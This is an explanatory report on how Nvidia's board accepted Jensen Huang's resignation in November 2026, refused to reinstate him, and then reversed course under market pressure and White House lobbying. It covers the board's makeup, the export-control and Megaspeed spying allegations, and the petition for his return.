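# How Nvidia's board went from refusing to approving Jensen Huang's return as chief executive, November 2026

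## Nvidia's directors and Huang's resignation on 12 November

Jensen Huang is a co-founder of Nvidia, the American company that supplies most of the chips used for advanced AI. He resigned as its chief executive on 12 November 2026. On 17 November the company's ten-member board of directors said that it did not intend to reinstate him. On 23 November it announced that the same ten directors had voted unanimously to reinstate him.

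Nvidia designs graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. It introduced the GPU in 1999 for computer games. GPUs also suit AI, because training a model requires huge numbers of multiplications that can run at the same time. Nvidia's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), the proxy statement sent to shareholders before their yearly vote, reports revenue of $215.9 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, 65% more than the year before. Of that, $193.7 billion came from data centers, which house the computers that AI companies use to build and run their models. Huang had been president, chief executive and a director since the company's founding in 1993.

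Huang held 3.58% of Nvidia's shares in March 2026, counting those in family trusts and a charitable foundation. BlackRock and Vanguard, the two big investment managers, each held more than twice as much. Some founders of technology companies keep special shares with enough extra votes to outvote everyone else, but each Nvidia share carries one vote. Huang therefore could not protect his job with his own shares, and keeping it depended on the board.

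### The board and its ten members

Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee a company on their behalf. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who manages the business from day to day. Kathleen Day, who lectures on corporate governance at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a board's duty is to represent the shareholders, not the chief executive (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*). Nvidia's directors serve one-year terms, and shareholders vote on each of them at the annual meeting in June. Between annual meetings, investors who have held at least 15% of the shares for a year can call a special meeting.

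An independent director is a board member who is not a company executive and who meets the stock exchange's tests of independence from management. Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade, requires a majority of the board to be independent. The board decides which of its members qualify, based on whether they have relationships that would interfere with their judgment as directors. Neither long service nor a large shareholding disqualifies a director. In May 2026 the board found every member independent except Huang, so his departure left it with no executives.

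Most boards also have a chair, who leads the board and presides at its meetings. Until 12 November Nvidia had never had one, because it reasoned that every director should have an equal voice. Instead, the lawyer Stephen Neal served as lead independent director. He could convene the independent directors, presided when Huang was absent, and was the main go-between with Huang on sensitive matters. Neal kept the title after the board appointed a chair.

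The table draws on Nvidia and on Huamani and Chan. The share counts are from March 2026 and include shares in trusts.

| Director | On the board since | Background | Ties to Nvidia | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey Jones (chair from 12 November) | 1993 | Former chief executive of Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software | Nvidia was a Synopsys customer | 7.0 million |
| Tench Coxe | 1993 | Venture capitalist, formerly at Sutter Hill Ventures | Early investor | 30.6 million |
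| Mark Stevens | 1993 to 2006, and again since 2008 | Venture capitalist, formerly at Sequoia Capital | Early investor | 34.1 million |
| Brooke Seawell | 1997 | Former finance chief of Synopsys | Nvidia was a Synopsys customer | 2.5 million |
| Dawn Hudson | 2013 | Former head of Pepsi-Cola North America | None beyond the board seat | 369,000 |
| Stephen Neal (lead independent director) | 2019 | Chairman emeritus of the law firm Cooley | Cooley is Nvidia's longtime law firm | 185,000 |
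| John Dabiri | 2020 | Engineering professor at Caltech | None beyond the board seat | 15,000 |
| Aarti Shah | 2020 | Former digital chief of the drug maker Eli Lilly | A son works at Nvidia | 26,000 |
| Melissa Lora | 2023 | Former president of Taco Bell International | None beyond the board seat | 1,800 |
| Suzanne Nora Johnson | July 2026 | Former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs | None beyond the board seat | Joined after the count |

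Four of the ten directors, Jones, Coxe, Stevens and Seawell, had joined in the 1990s and had worked with Huang for roughly three decades, which governance scholars would later hold against the board. They were also the directors with large holdings in the company, worth about $13.9 billion in total at the late-January share price of $187.67. It is hard to say how such a holding would influence a director, since it gives them strong reason to remove a chief executive who endangers the company and equally strong reason to keep one whom investors think irreplaceable.

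The board had also shrunk. Ellen Ochoa resigned in July 2025, Robert Burgess died that December, and Persis Drell left in January 2026. Drell said she was leaving for a new professional challenge and had no disagreement with the company, according to TechCentral.ie's *Stanford professor Persis Drell steps down from Nvidia's board of directors* (2026). Nora Johnson, the only director to join after that, had been on the board for four months when Huang resigned.

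Nvidia had no chief compliance officer. The board's nominating and governance committee already oversaw trade compliance, meaning whether Nvidia obeyed the rules on where it may sell. It also set the procedures for complaints under the code of conduct, which also binds the chief executive. Neal chaired the committee, and as of the June annual meeting its other members were Jones, Stevens, Dabiri and Lora. So half of the directors who would decide on Huang had, on paper, been overseeing both areas in which his trouble arose.

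### Export controls, Megaspeed and the reports about Huang

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced technology, including some AI chips, to certain countries and buyers. They keep Nvidia's most powerful chips from China, because the US government does not want China to match or overtake the United States in AI. When the government put new controls on Nvidia's H20 chips in the first half of fiscal 2026, the company's formula for executive bonuses automatically lowered the top revenue goal from $190 billion to $160 billion.

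According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026), which retells a New York Times investigation, Huang successfully lobbied the Trump administration to roll back tighter limits on sales to China. He also negotiated an arrangement that gives the US government a 25% share in certain chips it allows Nvidia to sell there.

Enforcing such rules depends on knowing where the chips end up. A buyer in Singapore may be able to order chips that a buyer in China cannot, and then pass them on. US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, had illegally diverted advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). Megaspeed was a major buyer of Nvidia's chips, and its vacant offices led people to ask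 whether it was a front for the Chinese government, according to CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026). A Tom's Hardware headline put the alleged smuggling at $2 billion worth of chips.

In late October the New York Times connected this investigation to Huang. According to ChinaTechNews.com's account of the story, American officials had concluded that a top Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset who sent information to Beijing, and surveillance had revealed the executive's close relationship with Huang. President Trump had been briefed on the findings and had chosen not to act. A second account, *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026), says instead that the government was investigating the executive, who may have been acting as a Chinese agent. The suspicion remains unproven, and Beijing denied it.

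Huang responded in an interview on 29 October, calling the dealings with Megaspeed and its officials "completely normal and not unusual" and saying that the US government had never told him of its suspicions. He said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" of the chips. The company added that customers such as Megaspeed received ordinary business information, but no trade secrets or anything relevant to national security, as reported in *Chinese woman close to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang accused of passing information* (2026).

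Despite the denials, the reports became more specific in early November. According to Tom's Hardware, US intelligence believed that the relationship had been romantic and was a "honeypot", an operation in which an agent seduces a target. The Republican leaders of three US House committees asked Huang to explain his dealings with the executive, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). Reports then emerged of a second relationship, with a senior Nvidia executive who reported to Huang.

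The second relationship was a familiar kind of workplace matter and had nothing to do with China. A chief executive has power over the pay and prospects of the people who report to him, and Nvidia's conduct rules tell staff and directors to avoid even the appearance of a conflict with the company's interests. The relationship with the Megaspeed executive was harder for a board to treat as private. If the officials were right, someone reporting to Beijing had direct access to the head of the company that makes the restricted chips. Even if they were wrong about the spying, Nvidia's chief executive had been close to an executive of a customer suspected of breaking export controls, so the directors had to ask whether Nvidia had checked that customer as strictly as any other. In either case, Huang might not have knowingly done anything unlawful.

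### Four days in November

The board first responded publicly on Sunday 8 November, when Nvidia announced an independent investigation, under a committee of independent directors, into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. The directors wrote that they had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised, and that they had confidence in Huang and his team.

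Huang wrote to employees the same day, in an email that Nvidia published as *A Message to Our Company*. He admitted to having been unfaithful to his wife, but did not say with whom. He apologized to his family, colleagues, board and shareholders, and promised to cooperate with the investigation. Later that month, Huamani and Chan and The Straits Times both wrote that Huang had admitted to an affair with the woman whom officials suspected of spying, but the email does not say this. Huang did not suggest that he would leave. He wrote that he was "fully committed to NVIDIA" and would work to earn back its confidence.

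On Tuesday 10 November Nvidia announced that the independent directors had hired the former federal prosecutor Joon H. Kim and his law firm to carry out the investigation. Huang resigned on 12 November.

On the morning of Thursday 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, "effective immediately". The board thanked him for "immeasurable contributions" and called his record profound. Daily Pioneer's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) noted in its subheading that the board gave no reason for his exit. Jones cited the company's code of conduct only later. Huang did not comment either, Martin (2026) observed in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*.

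Formally, Huang resigned, but there are good grounds to think that the directors forced him to. Hindustan Times' *Billionaires, business leaders, academics* (2026), published the same day and still treating the outcome as open, described the board members as meeting to decide his future as chief executive. The Straits Times wrote that the board had "apparently ousted" him, and Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) said that he stepped down "amid mounting pressure". These are journalists' characterizations, and the word "apparently" reflects how limited their knowledge was. Huang's own email is perhaps better evidence. On Sunday he meant to stay and win back trust, but on Thursday he left immediately with no permanent successor in place. He had probably learned something in between about what his board would accept. The directors have not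 given their account of those days, and none of them commented when the Associated Press asked later in the month. It is not known whether they demanded the resignation or Huang offered it after seeing that he had lost their support.

The board named Colette Kress interim chief executive to replace Huang. She also remained chief financial officer, a job she had held since September 2013 after nearly 25 years in finance roles at technology companies including Cisco and Microsoft. Kress knew Nvidia's accounts and investors, but Huang had always been in charge of the products. Jones said the board had full confidence in Kress and expected operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption.

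The board had long held that it needed no chair, but it appointed Jones to the role within hours of losing the only chief executive it had ever overseen. It also began searching inside and outside the company for a permanent successor. Forlini (2026), in *Nvidia's new chairman Harvey Jones is a 'charming elder statesman'*, expected Jones to lead that search and asked whether Jones, a director since 1993, had helped cause the crisis. Revell (2026) reported in *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO* that investors were concerned about the abrupt change. Nvidia kept to its plan to publish quarterly results on 17 November and take questions on a call that afternoon, where investors could hear from the new leadership.

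## 13 to 17 November: calls for Huang's return and the board's refusal

The campaign to bring Huang back began on Friday 13 November, the day after he left. A petition called "Stand with Jensen" started to circulate on social media that day, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. By Monday much of Silicon Valley had called for Huang's return, the Treasury secretary had called for an outside chief executive, and President Trump had said he would not mind Huang being reinstated. The board refused to reinstate him on Tuesday 17 November.

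### The "Stand with Jensen" petition

The organizers did not give their names. Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that they described the campaign on their website as an independent initiative by current and former Nvidia employees, partners and shareholders, and said that neither Nvidia nor Huang had endorsed it. In an open letter, they asked the directors to reinstate Huang while the independent investigation established the facts, unless the board had "compelling evidence" that his departure was in Nvidia's best interests.

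A board can replace a chief executive when it loses confidence in them, without first proving its case to the public. The organizers instead wanted Huang in office unless the directors could prove their case for removing him. They also asked the board to disclose the scope, independence and expected timeline of the investigation, to let Huang respond before any final decision, and to publish its concerns and the evidence behind them.

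The organizers' main argument concerned due process, the legal principle that accused people should be told the accusation and allowed to answer it before being punished. US law requires this of governments but generally not of a private company dealing with its chief executive, so the organizers were appealing more to fairness than to law. "We are concerned that Jensen was removed without meaningful due process," they wrote, in a passage that The Straits Times quoted. They had seen no evidence that the woman at the center of the controversy was a spy, and argued that suspicion or association alone could not justify ending Huang's leadership.

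The dates gave this argument some support. The directors had announced their outside investigator only on 10 November, two days before Huang resigned, which was too little time to settle a question about foreign intelligence. If the board had pushed Huang out because of the spying suspicion, it had acted before it had any findings. But the company had given no reason, so the organizers were guessing at the board's motive. The directors might instead have objected to the relationships themselves, one with a subordinate and one with an executive of a customer under investigation, and that objection would not have depended on proof of spying.

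Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, did address Huang's conduct when he signed the letter. He wrote that Huang had erred but that he did not believe anything Huang had done "rises to the bar of separating him from his company", according to The Straits Times' *Musk, Uber co-founder join call for Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia* (2026). This judgment about the seriousness of the misconduct holds up even if the board never cared about the spying.

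The website listed more than 150,000 signatures on the evening of Sunday 15 November. On Monday TechRadar's *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'* put the number at 175,000, and *Call It A Comeback?* (Lilly, 2026) put it above 179,000.

By Sunday, more than 7,500 signers had registered as current Nvidia employees, about 18% of a workforce of roughly 42,000, along with 1,400 former employees and more than 80,000 shareholders. Signers filled in their own affiliations, and the organizers acknowledged on the site that they had not verified them. Even if all 7,500 worked at Nvidia, more than four in five employees had not signed by then. Some of those may have agreed with the letter but not wanted to sign it while the company had a new boss. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* reported that not all of Nvidia's staff supported his return.

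The 80,000 self-described shareholders had little formal power either. The campaign's figures did not show how many shares its supporters owned, so nobody could tell whether they came near the 15% needed to call a special meeting. Without such a meeting, the directors could lawfully have ignored the letter until the annual meeting in June.

### Musk and other supporters

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, was the best-known signer. "I'm signing it," he wrote on his social network X on 13 November, US time, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk backs petition seeking Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (2026). Tim Sweeney of the games company Epic, Tobias Lütke of the shopping platform Shopify, YouTube co-founder Steve Chen and Garry Tan, who heads the startup incubator Y Combinator, also signed.

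On 14 November Musk added a commercial argument. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies to manufacture them, so its sales depend on how much capacity those suppliers set aside for it. Musk wrote that Huang had managed this brilliantly, but that many of the deals "were a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", and that Nvidia would lose at least some of them without him. He did not name any of these deals in the post, which Evertiq quoted. If he was right, the directors had a strong practical reason to want Huang back, but they were also to blame for the problem, because the board of a company this size should not let critical supplies depend on one person's informal agreements.

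Many of the other prominent supporters had something at stake. MIT Technology Review found that they included a significant faction of senior people from Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, and from the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, according to Newsroom America. They have an interest in open-source AI, models that anyone can download and run without relying on a large technology company. Critics object that such models lack guardrails and that the most popular ones are Chinese. Huang had become a leading defender of open models to policymakers. Supporters of open models worry about a few companies controlling AI, but many are also investors who profit when startups can build on cheap models. They may have been right that the board had treated Huang unfairly, but they were also trying to keep a powerful ally.

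On 13 November Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker, both major shareholders according to The Straits Times, urged the board to keep "all options" open. Their request was more cautious than the petition, which demanded Huang's immediate return, and the directors could have agreed to it without reversing any decision.

### Bessent calls for a shake-up and Trump does not object

The US government's views mattered more to Nvidia than the petition did, because the government controlled the company's exports and was investigating one of its large customers.

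On Sunday 15 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on Fox News that Nvidia should look "outside" the company for its next chief executive. "They need a dramatic shake-up," he said. He also called on Nvidia to say whether it had knowingly let smugglers get its chips into China. If people at Nvidia had tolerated smuggling, replacing Huang with a colleague might leave some of them in charge. By that standard, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, would not qualify for the permanent job, because she had been Nvidia's finance chief since 2013.

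President Trump took a different position the next morning, when reporters asked him about a reinstatement as he left for the Philippines and China. "I would not mind that," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang*. He added that he did not know whether the woman from Megaspeed was a Chinese spy. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that he "would certainly not mind" and that Huang had "learnt a big lesson".

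The Straits Times described Trump's words as an endorsement of the comeback and as part of "a surprising split" in the administration. They were weaker than an endorsement, because Trump did not ask the board to do anything or say that Nvidia needed Huang. But the directors could now assume that the president would not punish the company for taking Huang back, whatever his Treasury secretary had said on television the day before. Trump was also an ally who spoke with Huang often, so his goodwill did not show whether the spying suspicion was true.

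The administration was meanwhile getting stricter about the chips. On the same Monday the Commerce Department announced a rule change to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's chips at all, according to *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief*, a report by the news agency AFP in Gulf News. Renting let Chinese companies use the chips' computing power without anyone shipping the chips to China. A few days earlier Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, had published research suggesting that Chinese AI companies had far more access to Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips than previously estimated. Whoever led Nvidia would have to answer for its dealings with China, and Congress had more questions about Huang than about anyone else.

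### The refusal

The board's position was first reported on Monday 16 November, when an unnamed person familiar with the matter told Fox News that the board was not considering bringing Huang back, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Board Rules Out Jensen Huang's Return as CEO* (2026). Reuters reported the same, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Joins Petition Urging Nvidia to Restore Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's headline went a little further than the source, because a board that is not considering a return has not necessarily met and ruled one out. The Financial Times had already reported that Huang was discussing a possible return with people close to him, and one ally said that he was gathering executives to seek the White House's support.

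On Tuesday 17 November, a few hours before Nvidia published its results, Huang publicly offered to return. In a social media post, his first public statement since resigning, he acknowledged "serious mistakes" in his personal life and described an "outpouring" of support from employees, investors, business partners and customers. He wrote that he would be "honored to answer these calls" if the directors concluded that his return would serve Nvidia, its investors and staff, and the United States.

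The chairmen of three House committees announced on the same day that Huang had voluntarily agreed to a transcribed interview on 1 December. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, would follow on 2 December. The chairmen wanted to hear about the two men's roles in "a potential breach of our national security". If the directors had accepted Huang's offer that afternoon, he would have attended the interview two weeks later as chief executive.

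Nvidia released its results after the stock market closed and did not mention Huang's departure or his offer in the release. Executives normally open the analyst call that follows with the figures, but this time Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, spoke first. He told investors that Huang had resigned after a disclosure about personal behavior that was "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms" (quoted in Kahl, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*). The board, he said, "unanimously accepted his resignation and does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO".

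This was the first reason the board had given for Huang's exit, and it was a narrow one. Jones did not say which behavior he meant or who had disclosed it. His phrase could cover the relationship with a subordinate, the one with the Megaspeed executive, or both. He declined to discuss the circumstances of the resignation further and promised to communicate more when appropriate. Nvidia would not take questions on the subject that day, according to Global News' *Nvidia slams the door on former CEO amid blowout earnings report*.

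Peter Kahl, who writes a newsletter on corporate governance, argues that the board had excluded Huang for his conduct and not as a security risk. This seems to be a correct reading of the reason Jones gave. The petition therefore did little to answer the board, because its organizers had demanded evidence of spying and the board's stated reason did not depend on any spying having taken place. Even if the investigators cleared Huang of every suspicion involving China, he would still have breached the code. The board gave quite different reasons six days later.

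Jones did mention security when he discussed the search for a successor. He said the directors understood that "national security dynamics" and advanced chip technology were changing Nvidia's market. "Our new CEO will have to navigate those waters very carefully," he added, according to Gulf News. Jones did not say that Huang had failed to do so, but listeners could easily draw the comparison.

The directors would consider both internal and external candidates, although Bessent had demanded an outsider. Jones said the board wanted a permanent chief executive "as quickly as possible" but set no deadline: "we won't expedite the CEO before finding exactly the right person." Kress would run the company in the meantime. Nvidia also announced a new board committee on national security and trade compliance.

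### What "does not intend to reinstate" meant

The press largely treated the board's refusal as final. Global News wrote that Nvidia had slammed the door, and Deccan Chronicle ran the headline *Nvidia Board Closes the Door on Jensen Huang’s Return as CEO* (2026). The Straits Times was more careful and wrote that the board had put the question to rest "for now".

The refusal closed off the two proposals then before the board. The directors would not reinstate Huang on the basis of his post, nor would they grant the petition's request that he return to his office while the investigation ran. Jones also publicly committed the board to a search, which gave possible candidates reason to believe the job was open. US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors, so he could not safely have said this on an earnings call unless the directors meant it.

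Jones had stated only an intention, and did not say that Huang would never return or that the code of conduct barred him. The same directors could reverse their decision at any meeting, without a shareholder vote or waiting for the investigators. Keeping Kress as interim chief executive made a reversal easier because they would not have to break a contract with a permanent successor. The statement also covered only the post of chief executive, although Huang had given up his board seat too.

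In Jones's sentence, "unanimously" describes how the directors accepted the resignation, which they had announced five days earlier. He did not report a separate vote on Huang's offer, and the directors had only a few hours to hold one. If the unnamed source was right on Monday, the directors had decided their position before Huang made the offer. They may have spent little time considering whether his public willingness to return changed anything.

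### The results and the share price

The refusal came with excellent quarterly results. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier and above the $109.1 billion analysts had expected. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Adjusted earnings were $2.68 per share, against an expected $2.48. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, when analysts had predicted $125.1 billion.

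Kress raised Nvidia's growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%, although investors had wondered whether the company would abandon it. She told the analysts it was "business as usual at Nvidia", and the headline of *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Hinchliffe, 2026) quoted her as saying "We've got this". The company's outlook assumed no revenue from selling data center computing chips to China, so stricter export rules were less of a threat to it.

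Nvidia's shares rose in after-hours trading, by 5.2% according to The Straits Times and by more than 3% according to Gulf News. The figures probably differ because the two outlets checked the price at different times. The shares rose even though traders had been selling AI shares earlier on Tuesday out of worry about the sector.

The directors therefore faced no immediate punishment from the market for turning Huang down. But they could not take the rise in the share price as approval, because investors had learned of the results, the higher forecasts and the refusal within a short time of one another. Strong enough figures could have hidden considerable disappointment about Huang. The quarter had ended on 25 October, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), and Huang was still in charge then, so the revenue came from chips sold under him. Only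 the forecasts concerned how the company would do without him, and Kress had been interim chief executive for five days when she gave them.

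## 18 to 22 November: market losses, lobbying and the government assurances

Nvidia's shares soon lost the gain they had made after the 17 November results. They fell heavily that week, and by Friday 20 November the Nasdaq had lost all its 2026 gains, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them*. Over the weekend President Trump, with help from Vice President JD Vance, pressed the directors to take Huang back, and the government assured them that Huang was not a security threat. The board met on Sunday 22 November and reversed its decision.

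Nvidia and the White House have confirmed only the outline of this. The company said the board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", but Mollman pointed out in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that it did not identify the officials or the information they relied on. The White House communications director, Steven Cheung, said Trump was "totally involved". Trump said much more on the record, in a phone interview with CNBC on 23 November and in remarks to the New York Times. Most of the remaining detail comes from people who spoke anonymously to reporters, and the directors have not given their own account.

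### The fall in AI shares

AI shares had begun to fall before Huang left. On 5 November, a week before he resigned, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that this left the index about 12% below its October record. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the drop to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

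Any estimate of Nvidia's losses that starts from the share price's peak includes money investors lost while Huang was still chief executive. Only the fall after 12 November could have resulted from his departure, and the earlier worries, which had not gone away, may also have contributed to it. Traders were selling AI shares on 17 November before the board had publicly refused his return.

Tangermann blames the scandal for the whole decline, writing that Nvidia's shares sank after news of the affair broke and took the Nasdaq down with them. The dates fit this poorly, because the reports about the affair appeared in early November and Huang resigned on the 12th, but the fall Tangermann describes came the week after he resigned. If investors were reacting to Huang, they were more likely reacting to the prospect of Nvidia without him, which seemed more certain after the board refused to take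 him back.

The market's response to his return is better evidence that he mattered to investors. According to *Nvidia's one-man board* (Basu, 2026), Nvidia's shares rose by roughly a third on Monday 23 November, and Wall Street recovered more than half of the previous week's losses. Nvidia had published no new sales figures over the weekend to explain the jump. Some of it may have reflected relief that the government was backing the company.

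Whatever caused the later fall, the directors could no longer take reassurance from the share price, which had risen on Tuesday evening after they turned Huang down. They also stood to lose money themselves, since a 10% fall from the late-January price would have cost the four longest-serving directors about $1.4 billion together. Shareholders who had nothing to do with the scandal were losing money too.

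Trump told CNBC that the fall in Nvidia's shares had made it "a lot easier to convince" the directors the day before the interview than it would have been a week and a half earlier, according to *How Trump, Vance and a 'war room' brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026). His account of their thinking is plausible, but he was the person trying to change their minds, and none of the directors has said how much weight they gave the share price.

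### The allies' campaign

Huang's allies started lobbying within hours of his resignation, the Financial Times reported, according to Stanciuc. They included Travis Kalanick, the Uber co-founder who signed the petition; John Underwood, a Goldman Sachs executive; and the investors Gavin Baker, Brad Gerstner and Marc Andreessen. They ran what the newspaper called a "war room", and one of them set up a 45-minute call between Huang and Vance.

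If the Financial Times is right, Baker and Gerstner were already working to bring Huang back when they publicly asked the board on 13 November to keep its options open. In that case, a director who took their request as neutral advice from investors would have misread it.

The allies made two arguments to Trump, according to anonymous sources quoted in *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026). One was that Huang was "too big to fail", a phrase usually used for banks whose collapse would do so much damage that a government has to rescue them. The allies reasoned that Huang's absence was hurting Nvidia, that Nvidia's fall was hurting the stock market, and that the economy depended on both.

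The economic worry had some basis. The biggest technology companies had spent roughly $800 billion in 2026 on data centers and their equipment, according to Madhani and Rugaber (2026) of the Associated Press, in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*. Rising AI shares had also added to Americans' retirement savings and encouraged them to spend, and some economists feared that growth would slow if the market kept falling. But Huang had been gone for only ten days when the board met. The data centers were still going up, and Nvidia had just raised its forecasts. The allies were asking Trump to treat a fall in share prices as proof that Nvidia could not manage without Huang, when investors might only have needed time to get used to his successor.

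A Trump adviser told Curi and colleagues that the allies also tried to convince the president that Huang was a victim of the "deep state", Trump's term for officials who he believes secretly work against him. The argument suited Trump because he had distrusted the intelligence agencies since they investigated Russian help for his 2016 campaign, and because much of the case against Huang had reached the public through leaks.

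One of the leaked documents was a memo that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had sent to senior officials earlier in the year, with findings about Huang's relationship with the Megaspeed executive. A Rubio ally said that Rubio was "mortified" when it leaked with his name on it. A senior administration official complained that people were "weaponizing some true information" to make Huang look as bad as possible. The official also argued that the intelligence had never established that Huang was compromised or had knowingly broken US law.

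Huang's part in the campaign is disputed. A source told Curi and colleagues that "the President was pushing harder than Jensen" and that Huang had relied on pressure from the market and the economy to bring him back. But Huang had publicly offered to return on 17 November, and had reportedly been discussing it with people close to him before that. He was actively seeking to return, though he may have left the most forceful arguments to others.

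### Shareholders, employees and the successor search

The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* reports that shareholders and thousands of employees clamored for Huang's return for days. The number of employees is consistent with the petition's unverified count of about 7,500. Shareholders had little formal power before June, but employees could harm the company sooner by leaving, since the engineers who design AI chips can easily find work at a competitor.

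When the directors met on the 22nd, their search for a permanent chief executive was only ten days old, and it is not known whether they had approached anyone. They were therefore probably comparing Huang's return with keeping Colette Kress as interim chief during a search of unknown length.

The Financial Times reported that Kress had no part in the talks about Huang's return. Basu writes that the decision blindsided Nvidia's top executives. With Huang gone, nobody from management had a seat at the meeting. The directors were free to decide without consulting Kress, whose job was at stake, but she was also the person best placed to tell them whether customers, suppliers and staff were pulling away from Nvidia, as Musk had predicted when he wrote about Huang's handshake deals.

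### Trump's move from sympathy to lobbying

Trump's public statements in support of Huang's return grew stronger during the week. On Monday 16 November he had said only that he "would not mind" a reinstatement. At a White House briefing on Friday 20 November, after returning from China, he said he wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back", according to Mollman. He also said he had talked about Huang with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and that Xi had called Huang brilliant. On Sunday he urged the board directly to reinstate Huang, writing on Truth Social, "The Country needs Jensen's leadership at NVIDIA", as quoted by Gioino (2026) in *'Totally involved'*.

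Reporters disagree about when Trump began working privately for Huang's return. Madhani and Rugaber say the maneuvering began almost immediately after 12 November. The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026), reported that Trump resolved late the following week to do whatever he could for Huang. The later date fits the public record better. Trump was abroad for most of that week, and if he had already been lobbying hard on the 16th, he would probably have said something warmer than that he would not mind. He may well have been sympathetic from the start and told people so, which would explain the earlier date.

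His reasons were that the country was betting its growth on AI, that he believed Huang's knowledge was irreplaceable, and that he feared a Chinese firm might hire Huang. In a CNBC interview, he raised the question of whether Huang was a danger and answered, "No, it's a threat to lose him." When the interviewer asked whether the falling market had influenced him, he said, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term."

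The fear that China would recruit Huang is hard to reconcile with the assurance that he posed no security risk. If the government was confident of his loyalty, it had little reason to expect him to take his expertise to a Chinese competitor. Trump could answer that Huang would be loyal as long as Nvidia employed him, but then the danger of rejecting Huang would be part of the board's reason for trusting him.

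Trump also owned Nvidia shares, worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. The White House says that outside managers run the portfolio and that he has no say in it.

### The checks with Blanche and Clayton

Trump told the New York Times that he consulted Attorney General Todd Blanche and the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, before he backed Huang's return. "I had to go to them before I recommended this," he said, in remarks that Stanciuc quoted. He added that he could not push for Huang and then suddenly see somebody indicted.

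Trump has said on the record why he asked the two men, but not what they replied. He went ahead, so presumably neither warned him against it. Clayton might, for example, have told him that the agencies had cleared Huang, or only that they had not proved anything against him.

The Wall Street Journal adds that Blanche gave assurances, which the president, the vice president and other top officials relayed to board members during "a frantic 48 hours", according to Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026). If the 48 hours ended with the Sunday night meeting, they would have begun on Friday evening, soon after Trump's briefing.

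If that is how it went, the directors heard much of the Justice Department's view second-hand, from politicians who already wanted Huang back. A lawyer advising the board would have preferred to hear it from Blanche, ideally in writing, so that the directors could see what he was promising and what he was leaving out. It is not known whether Blanche or Clayton spoke to any director directly, or whether the board received anything in writing.

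### The two assurances

According to the New York Times' account, as Stanciuc relays it, Vance tried to get the directors an assurance that the administration did not see Huang as a national security threat and a statement that Huang was not facing criminal charges.

The evidence for the security assurance is strong. Nvidia said the government's input had left the board confident about security. Trump told CNBC that the directors "did ask for assurance on the national security threat" and that the government had given it, "at least with everything we know, and we know a lot". Political Wire's *Trump Spoke to Nvidia Board About Jensen Huang* (2026), which quotes CNBC's own article, gives Trump's words as "we gave him assurance", while Gioino has "them" instead of "him". Trump may have been thinking of one director, perhaps Jones as the chair, or he may have misspoken.

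The account of the assurance about criminal charges comes from anonymous sources. Neither Nvidia's statement nor Trump's remarks about what he had told the board mention charges. His worry about an indictment makes it likely that the subject came up. The directors had good reason to ask, because the Megaspeed investigation was still open and they would have had to remove Huang again if prosecutors charged him after his return. However, a statement that he faced no charges in November would not have ruled out charges later.

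Neither assurance addressed the code of conduct, which was the reason Jones had given investors on 17 November. An attorney general or intelligence chief cannot settle whether a chief executive should have a relationship with someone who reports to him, and by late November journalists were writing about two such relationships with Nvidia employees. Trump responded on that subject by saying that Huang had apologized to the company, the country, his family and his wife.

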